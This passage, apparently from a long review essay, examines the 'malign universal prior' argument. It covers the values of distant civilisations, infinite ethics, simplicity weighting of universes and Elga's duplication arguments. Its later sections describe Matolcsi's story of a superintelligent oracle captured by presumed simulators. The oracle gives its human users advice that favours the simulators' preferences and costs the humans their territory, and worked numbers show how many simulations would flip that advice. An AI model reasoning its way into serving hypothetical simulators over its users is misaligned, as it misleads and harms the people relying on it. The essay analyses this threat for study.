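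Most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond but give only modest amounts to charity, and they usually prefer local causes even when their money would do more good abroad. Oesterheld infers that most people are altruistic to some extent and care more about near events than distant ones. This is consistent with evolved agents having some concern for other universes, but not much.

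People may also value different things in distant matters than in near ones. Oesterheld separates "near values" from "far values", and gives the example of people who favour legalising cannabis but would be uneasy if their own daughter took it up. He relies on construal level theory, a psychological theory that we think concretely about close events and abstractly about those remote in space, time, social relation or likelihood. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed it, argue that abstract thinking serves a different purpose from concrete thinking and was important for planning, language and farming. Oesterheld takes this as a reason to expect the same division in other species that build civilisations, since they will have needed to plan, communicate and farm too.

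His most specific data come from a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues asked people to picture society in 2050 after some change, such as legal marijuana, relaxed abortion laws, success against climate change or a larger share of atheists. Participants judged how caring, moral and competent people would be in that society, what they would value, how much crime and poverty there would be, and how far the economy and technology would have advanced. They expected a more atheist society to be less friendly but more competent, and one with legal marijuana to be less friendly and less competent. Only their expectations about whether the change would make people more caring and moral reliably predicted whether they supported it today. Expectations about crime, poverty and economic development mattered in a few contexts or not at all. Several later studies found much the same in other policy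 areas.

If other evolved beings are like this, they might care more about whether we are kind to each other than about whether we are rich or even happy. Oesterheld is cautious about the result. The researchers never asked participants to rate the imagined societies' total welfare, so participants may have valued a moral population as a sign of a happy one. People also differ widely on what counts as moral, and he doubts that a devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would agree. Psychological findings often fail to replicate, and almost no studies examine how people care about alien civilisations. Participants also had a much closer connection to a society in 2050 than to another universe, since many could expect to live in it or have children who would.

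Other evidence suggests that distance makes people less partisan. Oesterheld cites work by Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri, who found that an abstract frame of mind weakened preferences for loyalty, authority and purity, all of which tend to favour one's own group. An agent thinking about us abstractly might therefore be less inclined to impose its local customs. But he also cites a study in which people judged the acts of extraterrestrials in a more relativist way than those of their own culture. An agent with that attitude might conclude that our conduct was not its concern.

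It is easier to tell whether evolved agents meet Oesterheld's first condition, which is caring about states of the world. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6 per cent described their ethics as consequentialist, while 44.1 per cent favoured theories based on duty or virtue. Yet 68.2 per cent would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and only 7.6 per cent would not. Oesterheld points out that people with strict rules against killing usually also want other people to commit fewer murders. This is a preference about outcomes, and it could extend to other universes.

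The values of a civilisation's average member may matter less than those of the people drawn to the idea of influencing other universes. The idea will attract people who enjoy strange philosophical arguments, so Oesterheld also looks at surveys of LessWrong readers and of effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Respondents are overwhelmingly liberal and much more concerned about animals than most people in Western countries. He treats this as weak evidence about similar thinkers elsewhere, partly because these communities have their own histories and partly because early enthusiasts for an idea are often unusual, as computer users in 1970 were compared with users today.

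Lukas Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tries to quantify how much evolved civilisations agree. ("ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, a later name for the kind of cooperation Oesterheld discusses.) He separates universe-wide values, which concern what happens anywhere, from purely local ones. He then asks how much he would value a benefit to the universe-wide values of a random evolved civilisation, if an equal benefit to his own values were worth 1.

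He thinks there is a one-third chance that he will end up with fairly simple values, such as a form of utilitarianism concerned with pleasure, and guesses that a third of the civilisations would then share them. Otherwise his values will be complicated products of human history, and he would value a benefit to the other civilisations a tenth as much as the same benefit to his own. The weighted average is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10, or about 18 per cent.

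Finnveden calls such figures wild guesses and later says that they "were terrible". He leaves out civilisations with purely local values because they do not affect his calculation, but we would need their share to know how many agents would want to influence us. He also excludes civilisations controlled by AI systems whose goals differ from those of their makers, although he expects them to be at most about as numerous as the others. Oesterheld likewise thinks that many long-lasting civilisations will eventually create artificial superintelligence, and that its values may differ from those of its makers. If so, even perfect knowledge of evolved values would cover only some of the agents capable of running the simulations.

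### Wants that stop at home

The evidence from humans is compatible with the view that most values are local and many of the rest are easy to satisfy. A rich civilisation might make its members safe, healthy and entertained, and pursue nothing further. Oesterheld expects some agents to care almost exclusively about their own part of the multiverse, out of egoism or because the rest seems absurd to them. He also thinks that most people probably care about little except their own well-being until it reaches some threshold.

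Success at home can turn an agent's attention to other universes, but only if it already cared what happens there. Suppose a civilisation wants to abolish suffering and has nearly done so in its own universe, so that further effort there would achieve very little. If it only wanted to abolish suffering at home, it has little left to do, but if it objects to suffering anywhere, nearly all the suffering it wants to prevent is now in other universes. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) mentions the same combination of diminishing returns within one universe and concern for other universes.

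Members of a civilisation may also value different things. If one inhabitant in a million cares about other universes and the rest have all they want, that small minority might have a great deal of computing power to itself. But the others could also forbid the project because they think it is dangerous or a waste of energy. We can't tell from the human evidence which is more likely.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth lists what must be true of the imagined civilisation for the argument to work. One condition is that its intelligent life must "care very much about acausally influencing the mathematical multiverse", the set of all universes that mathematics can describe. He adds that caring about this influence may be a philosophical mistake, but defers his argument for this. The mistake might be believing that those universes contain anyone to help, or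 letting those universes influence one's decisions even if they do.

In either case, the remark is a weaker objection than it first appears, because an agent that cares about other universes by mistake still has a motive to influence them. The objection is more serious if civilisations tend to correct their philosophical mistakes before they can simulate other universes, since the agents able to act would then have lost interest. It may not apply to galaxies beyond the cosmic horizon, whose inhabitants exist in the same sense as we do.

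### Whether one interested civilisation is enough

Xu's general answer to doubts about motive is that one simple universe with interested inhabitants is enough. He estimates that someone who uses the universal prior for an important decision will already have given it at least a million bytes of data, so any program that matches the data will be at least that long. He also estimates that specifying a universe with intelligent life takes at most about 1,000 bytes, which leaves nearly a million for specifying further properties that make the inhabitants more likely to care about this particular decision. He acknowledges that this reasoning is somewhat circular.

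The spare bytes, however, lower the program's weight relative to programs that match the same data without containing any interested agents. If one in every million equally simple inhabited universes has inhabitants who want to influence us, the penalty is about 20 bits. The fraction therefore matters even if at least one such universe exists, because it determines the penalty that the interested agents would have to overcome.

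One critic in the discussion of Christiano's story estimated a penalty of about 20 bits, or a probability of about one in a million. About 15 bits were for a civilisation deciding to influence the prior, and 5 were for it deciding to give misleading predictions at the crucial moment. Christiano replied that one in a million was surprisingly low but not totally indefensible, and that it depended on how many resources the influence required. A 20-bit penalty would matter little if the agents' program were hundreds of bits shorter than competing programs, but it would outweigh an advantage of only ten bits.

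Outside the universal prior, the fraction of civilisations interested in influencing us matters more directly. One such civilisation is enough to show that somebody has a reason to influence us, but whether a decision-maker here should expect the attempt depends on how many simulated copies of the decision-maker there are for each original. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, assumes that civilisations at our stage are fairly likely to develop the technology and the wish to run such simulations. He thinks that the number each could run would more than make up for the civilisations that run none. In his example, one civilisation runs a trillion simulations of a world like ours. If one civilisation in a billion did this and every copy counted equally, the copies would outnumber the originals by a thousand to one. If only one in a quadrillion did, the originals would outnumber the copies by the same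 ratio.

A reviewer of Xu's essay complained that the whole dispute depends on how many universes contain interested agents and how many contain people who use the prior to make decisions, and that none of the objections Xu answers addresses these numbers. He wanted at least a rough estimate of each.

The large number of universes is reassuring to Xu only if their inhabitants' values vary more or less independently, and Bostrom suggests they might not. Sufficiently advanced societies, with AI advisers and the ability to redesign themselves, might converge on a shared set of values, and he does not think humanity's failure to do so yet is strong evidence against this. He also suggests that AI systems with unintended goals might nearly all go wrong in the same direction. If advanced agents converge on impartial benevolence, almost all of them will care about us, but if they converge on minding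 their own business, there may be no one who wants anything from our universe, however many others exist.

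## How much another universe counts

An agent that values welfare everywhere has to compare gains in different universes to decide where to spend its resources. If there were only a few universes, it could count all their inhabitants equally, but this doesn't work for an infinite collection, such as the set of all computable universes. The usual solution is to give each universe a weight, but if the agent bases those weights on simplicity, it may give our universe almost no weight.

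### Infinite totals

Suppose that infinitely many universes each contain one life worth 1 unit. The total value is infinite, and adding or subtracting a finite amount leaves it infinite. It therefore stays the same whether an agent makes one of those lives twice as good or ruins a million of them. Anyone who judges acts by the total value of the world has to be indifferent between acts whose effects are finite. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* calls this "infinitarian paralysis". The total was also fixed in Lewis's system, but there the reason was that every alternative happened somewhere.

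Bostrom thinks we should give up a theory with this consequence unless the problem can be solved. In *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it comparatively easy to solve. He would have the agent count the welfare it adds or removes and ignore the total. Bostrom had considered this and objected that it abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, but Carlsmith is content with the aim of helping people. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that several ways of extending ordinary ethics to infinite cases have a similar result. On these views, if we can affect only a finite part of an infinite universe, we can reason as if only that part existed.

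This is enough for a person beside a pond, but it may not be enough for an agent trying to influence other universes, because that agent's influence might be infinite. Carlsmith explains how this could happen without strange physics. Suppose the universe contains infinitely many people almost exactly like you, all deciding whether to give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. If you give, that is strong evidence that they all give. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, would then treat your gift as saving infinitely many lives. Agents who simulate us could be in the same position. They hope to affect every decision-maker who takes their simulation into account, and there may be infinitely many, since the computable universes include endless variations on ours that differ only in something far away.

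Tarsney and Wilkinson regard acts with infinite predictable effects as an unresolved problem, and counting only the difference an act makes doesn't solve it. An act might bring infinitely many gains of 2 and infinitely many losses of 1. If the agent adds them up alternately, the running total rises without limit, but if it adds three losses after every gain, the total falls without limit. Isolated universes have no natural order, so the agent has no reason to prefer one answer to the other. As Carlsmith points out, even a minuscule chance of infinite good also has the same expected value as a certainty of it, and both beat any finite good. An agent that reasoned this way might neglect everyone in its own universe for a remote chance of influencing infinitely many others.

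Some infinite worlds can be compared without adding up their total value. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for infinitely many of them and worse for none, then that world is better. This is a version of what economists call the Pareto principle. But it conflicts with another attractive idea, that it doesn't matter which people have the good lives. Suppose the people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world A, every fourth person (1, 5, 9 and so on) has a good life, and everyone else's life is neutral. In world B, all the odd-numbered people have good lives, and everyone else's life is neutral. B is better for infinitely many people and worse for none, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But both worlds contain infinitely many good lives and infinitely many neutral ones, so we can pair each person in A with someone in B who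 is exactly as well off. If it doesn't matter who has the good lives, the two worlds then seem equally good.

Carlsmith would keep the Pareto principle and give up the other idea, though he admits that this has drawbacks. The principle would not help an agent decide whether to simulate us, because it applies only when nobody loses, and the computing power used to simulate us could have helped people in the agent's own universe.

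Other methods depend on how people or places are arranged. One compares outcomes by the amount of good inside a region that expands steadily from a starting point. It gives the right answer when every planet in an infinite space gets better, but Carlsmith objects that it would also count pulling infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together as an enormous improvement, though nobody living on them would notice. It also fails for universes with no spatial connection, because a region that starts in one never reaches another. Bostrom suggested representing infinite worlds by hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. Carlsmith replies that the results still depend on the order in which you list the places where value occurs.

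### Weighting by simplicity

Weighting universes doesn't require distances between them. The best-known proposal follows the universal prior in favoring short programs, and gives a universe whose shortest program is n bits long a weight of 2^(−n). The weights of all the universes then add up to no more than 1. If the best possible universe has a value of 1 and the worst a value of −1, the weighted total must lie between those limits, and it is the same whatever order the agent adds the universes in. An agent's acts can then change the total again. For example, improving a 20-bit universe by a tenth of a unit raises the total by about one ten-millionth.

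These weights keep the total value finite only if there is a limit to how good or bad a universe can be. Carlsmith observes that value can grow as fast as the weights shrink. If each universe in an infinite list has half the weight of the one before but contains twice as much good, they all contribute equally and the total is infinite. This can easily happen with computable universes, because changing a program to compute a vastly larger world may take only a few extra bits. Those bits divide the weight by ten or a hundred, while the population grows by a factor of trillions. The agent could cap the value of a single universe, but it would then have to be almost indifferent to what happened to additional people in a crowded one.

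It could instead give weights to the inhabitants, or to the moments of their lives. Describing a moment takes a program for the universe and instructions for finding that moment inside it. If the program takes 100 bits and the instructions take 200, the moment has a weight of 2^(−300). The weights of all moments in all universes then add up to no more than 1, even if some universes are infinite.

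In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, David Matolcsi (2024) finds the weighting of universes very intuitive, as a kind of Occam's razor applied to reality, but calls the weighting of moments "very wacky". He quotes a friend who accepts the weighting of moments and who once said that when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, it was "surely a great benefit to our souls". The hottest object is easy to describe, so people near it become easier to describe by reference to it. If this shortens their description by 20 bits, they count about a million times as much as before, and a headache in one of them would be worse than the same headache in hundreds of thousands of people elsewhere.

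Matolcsi allows that one might reject this example on a technicality, but the objection does not depend on it. Any weighting of this kind makes it an improvement to move people to simpler places, even if their lives go no better there. Carlsmith thinks this is arbitrary discrimination, and shows how much harm an agent might accept for such a move. Suppose there is an endless row of places, where the first has weight 1 and each later place has half the weight of the one before. A single happy person lives in the second place, so the total is 1/2. An agent could move this person to the first place, but doing so would create a suffering person in the fourth place and in every place after it. The happy life would then count for 1, and the infinitely many lives of suffering would together count for −1/4. The total would rise to 3/4, so under this weighting the agent should make the move.

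Matolcsi doesn't quite reject the weighting, though most people would take this as a good reason to. Without some way of weighting moments, the totals become infinite again, and he has no better proposal. In a later essay, *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he lists as a problem that the universal prior applies simplicity to a person's place in the universe as well as to the laws of nature. He thinks a different formalism may solve this, but he sees no way to avoid the choice of programming language, which he expects to be a problem for every formal prior.

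### Degrees of reality and degrees of concern

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers what the weights on possible worlds might stand for. They could express uncertainty about which world is real or, if all of them are, about which one we are in. Two other readings bear directly on how much a universe counts. The weights might measure how real each world is, as if some worlds contained more "reality fluid" than others. Or all the worlds might be equally real, with the weights measuring how much an agent cares about each.

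Dai's main complaint about all the readings is that the weights seem arbitrary. They are supposed to represent total ignorance, before any observation, yet nobody can calculate a program's length without first choosing a language. He asks where the information in that choice came from. He leans towards the reading on which the weights express how much someone cares, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, but he admits that this may only add another hard problem to the many we already have about values.

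A commenter objected that if the weights depend only on how much we care about each world, we might as well care only about worlds where everything goes our way. Dai replied that people do not in fact care like that. He asked whether the commenter, if given a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real, would put all his money into lottery tickets because he cared only about the worlds where he won. If he would go on behaving much as before, Dai suggested, he already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter conceded that this was a good point. The example shows that treating weights as concern needn't lead to wishful thinking, but it is weaker evidence that people care more about simple worlds. Someone who refuses to buy lottery tickets may just believe that the world is simple, without caring any less about the people in a complicated one.

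How we interpret the weights affects how an agent in another universe could reasonably value ours. If weights measure how real each universe is, they are the same for everybody, and an agent can be wrong about them. The agent would also need a reason to think that less real pain matters less, though that is a natural assumption. If weights express how much an agent cares about each universe, two well-informed agents can give ours different weights without either being mistaken, and an agent can ignore simplicity entirely.

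### A billion to one

Suppose now that the agents do weight universes by simplicity, that the shortest program for their universe is 100 bits long, and that the shortest program for ours is 130. The definitions alone then determine how the two universes compare:

2^(−100) / 2^(−130) = 2^30 = 1,073,741,824.

The agents give our universe about one billionth as much weight as their own, so they value one happy life in their universe as much as a billion equally happy lives in ours. They could be perfectly benevolent and know everything about us and still have almost no reason to devote resources to us.

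The two lengths are invented, because nobody knows the length of either program. But if the lengths differ, we should expect the agents' program to be shorter than ours. In the malign prior argument, the agents get much of their power from living in a universe with a very short program. If they share the target's measure of simplicity, the short program that makes their universe prominent in the target's prior also makes the target's universe unimportant to them. Each bit by which their program is shorter than ours doubles their universe's weight in the prior relative to ours, and halves how much our universe counts to them relative to their own.

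A benevolent agent of this sort that wanted human beings to flourish could also simulate flourishing human beings in its own universe, where each life would count a billion times as much as a life in ours. If it weighted moments as well as universes, it could make those lives count for even more by putting the computers next to an easily described landmark. It would want to influence us only if doing so produced far more good than the same computing power could produce directly.

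A factor of a billion isn't necessarily decisive, because the stakes might be enormous. Matolcsi notes that simulating humanity while it is still on Earth would take few resources compared with what is at stake in decisions that shape the whole future of a universe. If one such decision determined whether 10^20 happy lives came to exist here, those lives would count for as much as roughly a hundred billion lives in the agents' universe. That might justify a good deal of computing, depending on the resources the attempt would take. But if the gap were 100 bits, the same 10^20 lives would count for less than a billionth of one life in the agents' universe.

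### Whose measure of simplicity

Christiano's 2021 story suggests an answer to this difficulty, though he did not write it as one. The civilisation in the story lives in a universe that is simple by the target's standard, but its members do not care about that standard. They suspect that the target's world matters more than their own.

The difficulty arose because the calculation used the same two lengths to determine both how prominent the agents were in our prior and how much we mattered to them. With separate standards, there are four lengths. The numbers below, again invented, describe a case like the one in the story.

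| Standard of simplicity | Agents' universe | Target's universe | What the comparison affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's programming language | 100 bits | 130 bits | How much influence the agents can have |
| The agents' own standard | 150 bits | 140 bits | How much they want to use it |

By these agents' own standard, the target's universe counts 1,024 times as much as theirs. They have both a short program in the target's language and a strong reason to exploit it. In the story, they choose whom to influence by considering together how probable their universe is under a person's prior and how valuable it would be to change that person's predictions.

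A loss of weight in the target's prior may hardly matter to such agents, but a loss of concern for the target's universe always does. In Christiano's example, the agents' predictions start out a thousand times as probable as those of the intended model, which gives them 99.9 per cent of the target's confidence. If their weight falls by half, they still have 99.8 per cent, so they can lose many bits before their influence shrinks much. But if they care half as much about the target's universe, the value of influencing it falls by half, and losing 30 bits of concern divides that value by a billion, however dominant their predictions are.

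The two standards can differ only by a limited amount, because a program written in one language will run in another if a translator is placed before it. The agents' standard can cancel a 30-bit gap only if the translators in the two directions total at least 30 bits. Thirty bits is less than four bytes, and the program lengths Xu gives for the Game of Life vary between languages by far more than that. A 30-bit gap could easily disappear, but a gap of many thousands of bits would disappear only for much stranger agents.

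There is some reason to expect that a different standard of simplicity would narrow the gap, although it could also widen it. These agents come to our attention only if their universe has an exceptionally short program in the target's language, and something exceptional by one standard is usually less exceptional by another. This tendency is weaker if advanced civilisations arrive at similar ideas of what is simple.

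The answer also works better if weights express concern. If they measure reality, there is one correct standard, and the agents cannot make our universe count for more by finding it meaningful. They can still have a short program in the target's language if the target is using the wrong standard. But if the target's standard is correct and the agents know it, the full factor of a billion applies again, and the target has least to fear from them.

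Matolcsi thinks that questions about very simple universes are a distraction, because the simulators could live in universes similar to ours and run more simulations. The programs for their universe and ours would then differ little in length. For agents beyond our cosmic horizon there would be no difference, since one program computes both their region and ours, and any difference in how much the two regions count would have to come from how moments are weighted. Such agents might care about us nearly as much as about their neighbours. But they would not have the advantage of a shorter program, so their influence would have to come from the number of copies of us they could run.

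## How a simulation could affect a decision in a universe it never touches

Making copies of someone can change what he ought to believe about himself, and therefore what he ought to do, without doing anything to him. This can happen if he knows that the copies exist and cannot tell whether he is one of them. The philosopher Adam Elga explored this in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), using a story set in a single universe.

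### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. He knows the Force never sends false or misleading messages. The message says the Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so both are now reading this message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering in the next ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

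The Force cannot reach the real Dr. Evil, who does not care what happens to his duplicates. Elga argues that once Dr. Evil has read the Force's message, he can no longer dismiss a duplicate as someone unlucky who wrongly believes himself to be Dr. Evil. He now knows that two people are in exactly his state of mind, and that both remember growing up as an evil mastermind, though only one of them did. He can't tell from his memories which one he is. His plans are not worth the risk of torture, so he should surrender.

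A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so it specifies where you are as well as what the world is like. Two centred worlds are similar if they share a possible world and the marked people could not tell their situations apart. Elga's indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence, or degree of belief, so Dr. Evil should be 50 per cent confident that he is Dup.

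To defend the figure of 50 per cent, Elga describes a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. They also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. In the first version, only Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes should still be 10 per cent confident of heads, because he knew all along that somebody would wake in exactly this state. "Heads, and I am Al" is then one-ninth as likely as "tails, and I am the duplicate". In the second version, both men wake and the toss doesn't affect which of them is which, so "heads, and I am Al" is also one-ninth as likely as "tails, and I am Al". If the ratio from the first version also holds in the second, the two tails possibilities are equally likely. The same reasoning makes the two heads possibilities equally likely, so each man should be 50 per cent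 confident that he is Al.

The argument's weak point is its claim that waking gives the man no evidence about the coin. If he had even a slight reason to trust his memory of being Al, waking would be slight evidence of heads. The argument therefore comes close to assuming its conclusion.

### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects more broadly that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces a risk, because she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Someone wondering whether a nuclear attack will hit an American city this century is uncertain, and has no good reason to settle on any number. Weatherson thinks that not knowing which duplicate you are is like the nuclear case. Dr. Evil has no reason to favour either answer, but it doesn't follow that he should give each a probability of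 exactly one half. He could instead give each a range, say from 20 to 80 per cent.

Weatherson answers the coin argument with a story about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. She gives a probability of one-sixth to the die having landed on 2, but no definite probability to horse 2 winning. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she no longer has a definite probability for the die having landed on 2 either. In the same way, a man who wakes knowing that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al may no longer have a definite probability for heads.

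The principle also causes a problem when there are infinitely many duplicates. Another of Weatherson's characters, Morgan, learns that she is one of infinitely many duplicates, each with its own serial number. If she gives every number the same probability, that probability has to be zero, but she is certain that she has some number. This breaks the usual rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. A decision-maker with infinitely many copies therefore needs some way of giving them unequal weights.

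With a finite number of copies, Weatherson's objection weakens the case for an exact probability more than it weakens the threat. If Dr. Evil's probability of being Dup is anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent, he still has good reason to surrender. He could safely ignore the message only if the whole range were close to zero. A theory of evidence that Weatherson mentions but does not rely on would weaken the threat more. It holds that a person's evidence includes whatever he knows. If the real Dr. Evil knows that he is on the moon, his evidence rules out being Dup, even though Dup would claim to know the same thing.

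Elga was uneasy about his conclusion because it suggested that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his battlestation in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

His principle covers only duplicates within one possible world, which limits how it applies to other universes. Without this limit, you would have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world as that you are living your ordinary life. You can't use the principle to work out whether simulators exist, because that depends on which possible world is actual. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody is running a million copies of you, and a 99 per cent chance that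 nobody is running any. The principle by itself then gives you a probability of just under 1 per cent of being a copy, and adding more copies can't raise it above 1 per cent. Copies in other universes can make it likely that you are a copy only if you are already fairly confident that those universes are part of the actual world and that some of them contain simulators.

### Without the message

Elga also retells Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who dusts brains in vats. The man notices that a program is giving the brains the experiences of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. Nobody has threatened him or told him anything, but he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains.

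Simulators who want to influence an agent in a causally isolated universe cannot send it a message. The agent has to work out for itself that simulators probably exist, that they would run copies of it facing this particular decision, which choice they would prefer, and that they would reward that choice. The simulators, in turn, have to expect the agent to work all this out, since otherwise rewarding the copies would not influence it.

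In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case*, David Matolcsi imagines a target that such a simulation could influence. Humanity has built a superintelligent oracle, an AI that always tries honestly to predict what people will observe after each decision they might make. A neighbouring alien civilisation is demanding territory. The humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve, looking back in ten years, of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any ordinary calculation the humans would win the war, and they would lose a lot by giving in to the demands, which are unjust.

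The oracle, however, concludes that it is probably in a simulation. Simulating an oracle answering an important question would take little computing power, because the simulation need only contain the oracle and what it observes. If some civilisations run such simulations, there could be millions of them for every time a real oracle answers such a question. The oracle has never seen any sign of outside interference, but the simulators might interfere only after it has answered.

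It then asks why anyone would create such a simulation. One natural reason is to make oracles in base reality reason in exactly this way. Matolcsi calls this anthropic capture, in which simulators convince a decision-maker that it is probably in a simulation, so that it does what they would reward. The oracle tries to work out what the simulators want by considering which civilisations are likely to arise across the multiverse. It finds that human values are rather unusual, while the aliens' values seem more common. The simulators therefore probably favour the aliens, and will show the oracle an approving President if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war. The oracle predicts that giving in is more likely to win approval, and the humans follow its advice.

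The simulators influence the oracle, whose only goal is to predict correctly, by changing which answer it believes is correct. They make the new answer correct in a simulation, but in base reality it is wrong, and the humans lose their territory. Matolcsi partly blames the humans for asking only how probable approval was and ignoring how much more depends on the decision in base reality.

The people who rely on the oracle may not share its belief that it is probably in a simulation. In the story, a poor farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens asks why anyone who only wanted to influence an oracle would simulate his whole life in detail. The oracle agrees that this would be a good point if he existed, but it thinks he is probably only the one sentence it has heard him speak. The farmer has much better evidence than the oracle that he is in base reality. Simulators could therefore gain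 control of an adviser through reasoning that would not persuade anyone it advises.

### From counting copies to a changed answer

Some invented numbers show how many copies this takes. Suppose that on ordinary evidence the President has a 90 per cent chance of approving after a war and a 30 per cent chance after a concession. Let s be the share of all oracles facing exactly this question, simulated or not, that are in simulations where the President always approves of a concession and never of a war. If the oracle thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, its predictions are

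approval after war = 0.9 × (1 − s)

approval after concession = 0.3 × (1 − s) + s.

| Share of oracles in rewarding simulations | Approval after war | Approval after concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 9% | 81.9% | 36.3% |
| 37.5% | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 50% | 45% | 65% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 99.3% |

The oracle's advice changes once s passes 37.5 per cent, which is three rewarding simulations for every five other oracles. So the advice can change even if the oracle thinks it is probably not in a simulation, and a much smaller share would be enough if the choice were closer. But a simulation counts towards s only if its owners reward the answer they want. Historians who ran faithful simulations of the crisis without interfering would add to the oracles for whom the ordinary evidence is right. If 99 per cent of oracles were in simulations but only 9 per cent were in rewarding ones, the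 oracle would still recommend war.

The oracle must also guess what the simulators want. Suppose 99 per cent of oracles are in simulations run by somebody with a preference, and that 51 per cent of these simulations reward a concession while 49 per cent reward war. The probability of approval is then about 50.8 per cent after a concession and 49.4 per cent after a war. The oracle recommends a concession because it estimates that slightly more simulations reward one, although everything it knows about the actual dispute favours war. An error of two percentage points in that estimate would reverse the advice.

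Finally, the oracle has to believe that the simulators will provide the rewards. If a simulation stops as soon as the oracle has answered, no approving President ever appears in it, so the oracle has no reason to predict one. Simulators who want to influence base reality must therefore be agents who would provide the rewards, or at least a well-informed target must think that they are.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

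An oracle that relies on the universal prior gives more weight to copies with shorter programs. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth calls the target's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. Predictoria contains somebody who uses the universal prior to make important decisions. Adversaria is a simple universe whose civilisation wants to influence Predictoria. That civilisation simulates Predictoria from the point of view of Predictoria's important decision-makers and intervenes in the simulation just after they decide.

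Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai of the program for the real Predictoria with the program for one of the copies. Dai assumes for simplicity that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws of physics, and that Adversaria builds each copy as a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The two description lengths are then

real Predictoria = laws + Predictoria's starting conditions + directions to Predictoria

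one copy = the same laws + Adversaria's starting conditions + directions to the copy.

The program for the copy doesn't have to describe Adversaria's civilisation, its computers or its plans, because all of these develop from the starting conditions. If each program uses 100 bits for the laws, 60 for the starting conditions and 70 for the directions, both are 230 bits long and have equal weight. If Adversaria runs a trillion copies, together they have a trillion times the weight of the original.

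The lengths are invented, and the last step depends heavily on the 70 bits for directions. Each place needs different directions, so only a limited number of places can have short ones. If the real Predictoria were conspicuous enough in its universe to be found with 20 bits, at most about a million places in Adversaria could have directions that short. Even if Adversaria turned its whole universe into copies, together they could outweigh the original by no more than about a million to one. For this reason, one reply under Wyeth's post denies that running a trillion simulations makes a civilisation count for a trillion times as much as running one.

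Running a simulation in a place that is easier to describe can also substitute for running more copies. Matolcsi notes that under the universal prior, the simulators might need only one simulation if they ran it in a place that was very easy to describe. With the same laws and starting conditions, a single copy whose location takes 30 bits to describe would have about as much weight as a trillion copies whose locations take 70 bits each.

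A sceptic might object that a program which predicts accurately for years and then goes wrong at a chosen moment must be longer than one that stays accurate. Xu answers that nobody has to write the change into the program, because the agents in the simulated universe decide to make it, just as they decided to predict accurately until then. This answer is sound for the agents' general strategy, but specifying which decision they will choose still adds length.

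Another difficulty is that nothing strange has happened in Predictoria so far. If Predictoria is probably a copy, its inhabitants should expect the laws of physics to break down around important decisions, and each uneventful decision should make them less worried. Dai replies that the simulators can stop a copy some time after intervening in it and use the computing power to start another from an untouched simulation of Predictoria, so there would always be plenty of copies with an uneventful history so far. Wyeth thinks Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation, because only so many moments can have short descriptions and the important ones must become rarer. But he accepts that this might take many years, and that the worry could persist around important decisions until then.

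Wyeth finds a different advantage for Adversaria more persuasive. Someone using the universal prior doesn't start by assuming that they are a living thing or a computer on a planet. Their data might have come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the ordinary program for Predictoria must use bits to locate one particular sensor. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision-makers, so a program that runs Adversaria has already narrowed the search to places with intelligent life. But that program also has to specify Adversaria's laws, and Wyeth can't tell whether this takes more bits than the narrower search saves.

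His remaining reservations are about the other conditions the argument requires. Intelligent life must appear fairly early in Adversaria's history because, as Abram Demski pointed out to him, directions to a very late time may be long. The people of Predictoria must also be able to work out what Adversaria's inhabitants want, although they can at best approximate the reasoning that the prior calls for. Even if every condition holds, he thinks Adversaria would not be drastically more probable than the alternatives and would become less probable with time. He compares the argument to that of someone who is so surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock that they infer a God with a personal interest in them. He guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

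The comparison also shows that this version is least threatening to people who assume that any reasoner must have a brain or a computer. They are not surprised to find one, so Adversaria gains nothing by explaining it. For them, the universal prior adds little to the danger, leaving the simpler argument that there may be many copies.

### In what sense this is influence

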